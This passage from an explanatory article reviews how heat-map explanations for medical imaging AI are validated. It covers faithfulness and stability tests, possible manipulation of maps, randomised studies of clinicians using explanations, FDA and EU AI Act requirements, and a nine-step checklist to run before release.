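Software can also screen each map as it appears. *Explainable CNN–Radiomics Fusion and Ensemble Learning for Multimodal Lesion Classification* (2025) describes a dental system that rejects a Grad-CAM region if it covers less than 1% of the image or more than 30% of the outer border. It rejected 647 of 2,285 regions, or 28%. This catches maps that are useless for locating a lesion. But it would also reject a map that correctly shows a model relying on a small metal token in the corner of a chest film, which would hide a flaw the hospital needs to know about. Developers should therefore investigate rejected maps as well as discard them.

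Test results may no longer apply after any model update, because retraining can change the evidence the network relies on without changing its accuracy. Automatic tests are much easier to repeat than expert review, so the developer can rerun them after each update and reserve expert review for films on which the explanation map has changed.

### Who would attack a heat map?

An attacker needs access and a motive. Someone who can alter films in a hospital's archive could do more harm by erasing a tumour, and someone who can alter the stored heat maps could replace one with another picture, so neither would need an optimised perturbation.

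An attack makes more sense if somebody will review the result. A clinic that bills insurers for invented fractures might alter its films so that the model reports a fracture and the heat map highlights a believable spot on the bone, since a strange map might make the insurer suspicious. The clinic would have to know how the model works or attack it without that knowledge, which is harder. Zhang and colleagues attacked a commercial prototype without that knowledge, but they did not try to move its heat maps to a chosen place.

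The developer has the best access to the model and perhaps the strongest motive to manipulate its explanations. A company could lose sales if its heat maps showed that its pneumonia model relied on metal tokens. It can train the model to produce misleading maps, or choose the test settings that make the maps look best, without altering any films. Seth and Sankarapu warn that developers can also optimise explanations for one score while making them less accurate about the model.

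Ordinary changes, such as image compression, affect so many films that they are probably a larger risk to most hospitals than outside attackers. If a hospital takes 100,000 films a year and compression moves the highlight to the wrong place on 1% of them, the result is 1,000 misleading maps. An attacker would have to alter 1,000 films to produce as many, but could choose which patients to target.

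The effect of changing scanners is harder to estimate. Repetto and colleagues found that lower contrast alone changed many maps while the network stayed accurate, but a new scanner changes more than contrast. Al-Hammad and colleagues point out that a model could remain accurate at another site while relying on different features, and only two of their 61 studies tested the model on data from elsewhere. A hospital could compare the maps of patients imaged on both the old and new machines within a few days. Some differences would come from changes in the patient, so it should also compare pairs of films from the same machine.

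### Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Even a faithful and stable heat map is useful at the bedside only if it helps the clinician make a better decision, for instance by exposing a mistake. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

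The participants saw each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest film, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the patient's acute respiratory failure. They assessed two cases without AI and six with its predictions, three of which came from deliberately biased models. Half of the participants also saw heat maps. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

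| | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That range includes benefits large enough to be useful, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than without AI. If the true benefit is 2.3 points, a study of the same design would need more than 4,000 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

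One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a map of this model that highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Despite this warning, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Better tests of faithfulness would not have solved this problem, because the map already seems to have been faithful to the model.

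Research on other specialties gives mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. The gain was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) gave some participants saliency maps along with predictions about genetic syndromes. These participants found the support useful, but it had little effect on their diagnoses.

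In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), radiologists reading mammograms were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, and wrong 72% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. They often looked at the heat map, even before the suggestion, but their errors did not differ significantly between the groups with and without explanations. People designed these heat maps by hand, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to highlighting, not whether any particular explanation method works.

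*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured an effect on decisions, 23 reported a positive one. This figure overstates the benefit of explanations, because it includes studies in which much of the benefit came from the AI's prediction. In one, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The additional gain from the map, about seven of 875 readings, was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that changed because of the explanation changed for the worse.

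Only one study in the review put explanations into routine care in real time. It gave 45 emergency physicians predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, and found no effect on their diagnoses. In another study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

Clinicians' opinions are a poor substitute for such measurements, because greater trust is harmful when the model is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues found that 24 of 33 studies reported greater trust, but only six of the 51 explicitly tested whether explanations prevent people from accepting a wrong prediction. Two of those six found that explanations helped.

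In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis while an AI gave safe or unsafe advice. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians did not look more closely at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. If physicians have no reason to look for a warning in an explanation, they may miss it.

Ud Din and colleagues think similar cases or counterfactuals are more promising than heat maps, because clinicians have to compare alternatives. This is plausible but not yet well supported. Their strongest study found that counterfactuals improved understanding and trust, but its 118 participants were not experts. The two studies they cite for reducing automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice uncritically, had 10 and 16 participants.

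### When a plausible map is informative

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why a convincing heat map may not improve decisions. It proposes five guidelines, based partly on a study with 30 neurosurgeons. Clinicians should be able to understand an explanation and use it in their reasoning, and software should produce it quickly enough for the task. The explanation should also be truthful, meaning faithful to the model. It should look plausible when the model is right and implausible when the model is wrong, which the paper calls informative plausibility.

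An example shows the value of this last property. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 scans right, and a clinician finds the map plausible for 90% of the right predictions and 85% of the wrong ones. The clinician then finds 72 maps plausible for right predictions and 17 for wrong ones, so a plausible map raises the chance that the model is right from 80% to only 81%. If only 20% of the maps for wrong predictions looked plausible, the chance would rise to 95%. A survey limited to correct predictions would miss this difference, because the clinician finds 90% of those maps plausible in both cases.

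Jin and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on two tasks that combine several types of image of the same patient, such as different MRI sequences. They concluded that none was adequate for clinical use. The methods were understandable and partly relevant to clinical reasoning, but they failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility. Combining image types makes the task harder because radiologists typically look for anatomy in one MRI sequence and disease in another, so a heat map can mark the right place in the wrong sequence.

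Tests of informative plausibility also have to allow for shortcuts. A test that compares plausibility only with correctness would penalise a map that faithfully highlights the metal token when the prediction is correct. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by letting developers also compare plausibility with measures of bias. They advise developers to put truthfulness first when choosing methods.

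### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI software used in healthcare. According to the University of Michigan, the FDA's guidance is that developers should make the model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning. FDA guidance is generally not binding. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis of its advice, but the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

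Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. This duty does not apply yet, because amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The European Commission's original proposal reserved the later date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

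Article 13 does not set a test of faithfulness or stability for explanations, and the FDA does not appear to either. A manufacturer might satisfy a transparency requirement with clear instructions and good information about accuracy, without any heat map. Approval of a product therefore doesn't show that anyone has tested its explanations. Ud Din and colleagues also argue that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that providing an explanation makes AI safer.

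### Are explanations the right safeguard?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to justify individual decisions to clinicians or patients. It recommends thorough validation of the model instead, both inside and outside the hospital that developed it. The pneumonia model that relies on metal tokens supports this view, because testing it at a hospital with different tokens would expose the failure even if nobody could interpret its heat maps.

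But validation reveals a problem only if the test data differ from the training data in the relevant way. If the new hospital uses the same tokens and has similar rates of pneumonia, the model may pass. When it fails, the developer can't work out what to fix from accuracy figures, but might be able to from a faithful explanation. This supports giving explanations to developers more than it supports showing them to every clinician.

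*Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) proposes calibrated confidence scores, alerts for patients unlike those in the training data, and relevant reference cases to help clinicians decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice. An alert for an unfamiliar image could warn a clinician about a new scanner in a way a heat map can't.

These indicators need testing too. Suppose 30% of patients over 80 with respiratory failure have pneumonia, and a model gives each of them a 30% probability of having it. The model is perfectly calibrated for this group, but its predictions don't distinguish the patients who have pneumonia from those who don't. Its calibration could also fail at a hospital where pneumonia is more common.

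Savage, Sulam and colleagues (2026), in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, think that explanations can be useful if they are technically robust and suit both the user and the task. A box around a finding may be enough for measuring an aneurysm. For estimating a child's bone age, where no single abnormality determines the answer, similar cases may be more useful than a heat map. Their framework also sets out tasks for the developer, the vendor and the hospital, including rechecking reliability as explanations change.

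These positions are more compatible than they sound, because a developer can validate the model, display calibrated confidence and still use explanations to look for shortcuts. The dispute matters most when deciding what to show clinicians, and the evidence for showing them a heat map is weak. A reasonable default is to leave it out unless it improves decisions in the intended task.

### A sequence of checks before release

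A developer of a chest X-ray model with a heat map could start with the checks that take the least effort and fix any failure before going on.

1. Write down what the map is supposed to tell the clinician. Fix the explanation method, baseline, colour scale and pass marks before looking at any test results. Keep a set of films from at least one outside hospital for the final tests.

2. Produce the map twice for each unaltered film. If the two maps differ visibly, average more samples or choose another method. Record the remaining difference, because later tests have to exceed it.

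3. Randomise the network's weights and compare the maps exactly as the clinician would see them. Reject the method if the map hardly changes.

4. Train the same network design on a task with a known answer, such as detecting a faint patch that the developer has added to random films. Confirm that covering the patch destroys the prediction, then check whether the map finds it. Vary the size and contrast of the patch.

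5. Cover the highlighted region on every test film and compare the drop in probability with the drop from covering random regions of the same size. Repeat this with at least two kinds of fill. If the highlighted region matters no more than a random one, the map has failed. If it matters but lies on a token or a tube, the map may be right and the model needs fixing.

6. Apply the hospital's own compression and contrast settings, and use films from different scanners. Compare maps only where the prediction has stayed nearly the same, and report the worst films as well as the average.

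7. Attack the map that the clinician will see, including any averaging. Use random noise of the same size as a comparison, and check that more steps no longer make the attack stronger. Test separately whether an attack can flip the diagnosis and leave the map in place.

8. Randomly assign clinicians to see the prediction alone or the prediction with the map. Include enough wrong predictions to measure how often they accept them. Include some deliberately false maps too. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes one way to make false explanations for patient records, by shuffling which contribution belongs to which feature. For films, the developer could swap maps between patients. If clinicians do equally well with swapped maps, the real ones aren't helping them. If the real maps make clinicians accept more wrong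 predictions, leave them off the screen.

9. Give the hospital the results, including the failures, along with a fixed set of films and their maps. After each update, rerun steps 2 to 7 and have a radiologist review the films whose maps changed by more than the difference recorded in step 2. Repeat the clinician study if the update changes how the map looks or what it highlights.
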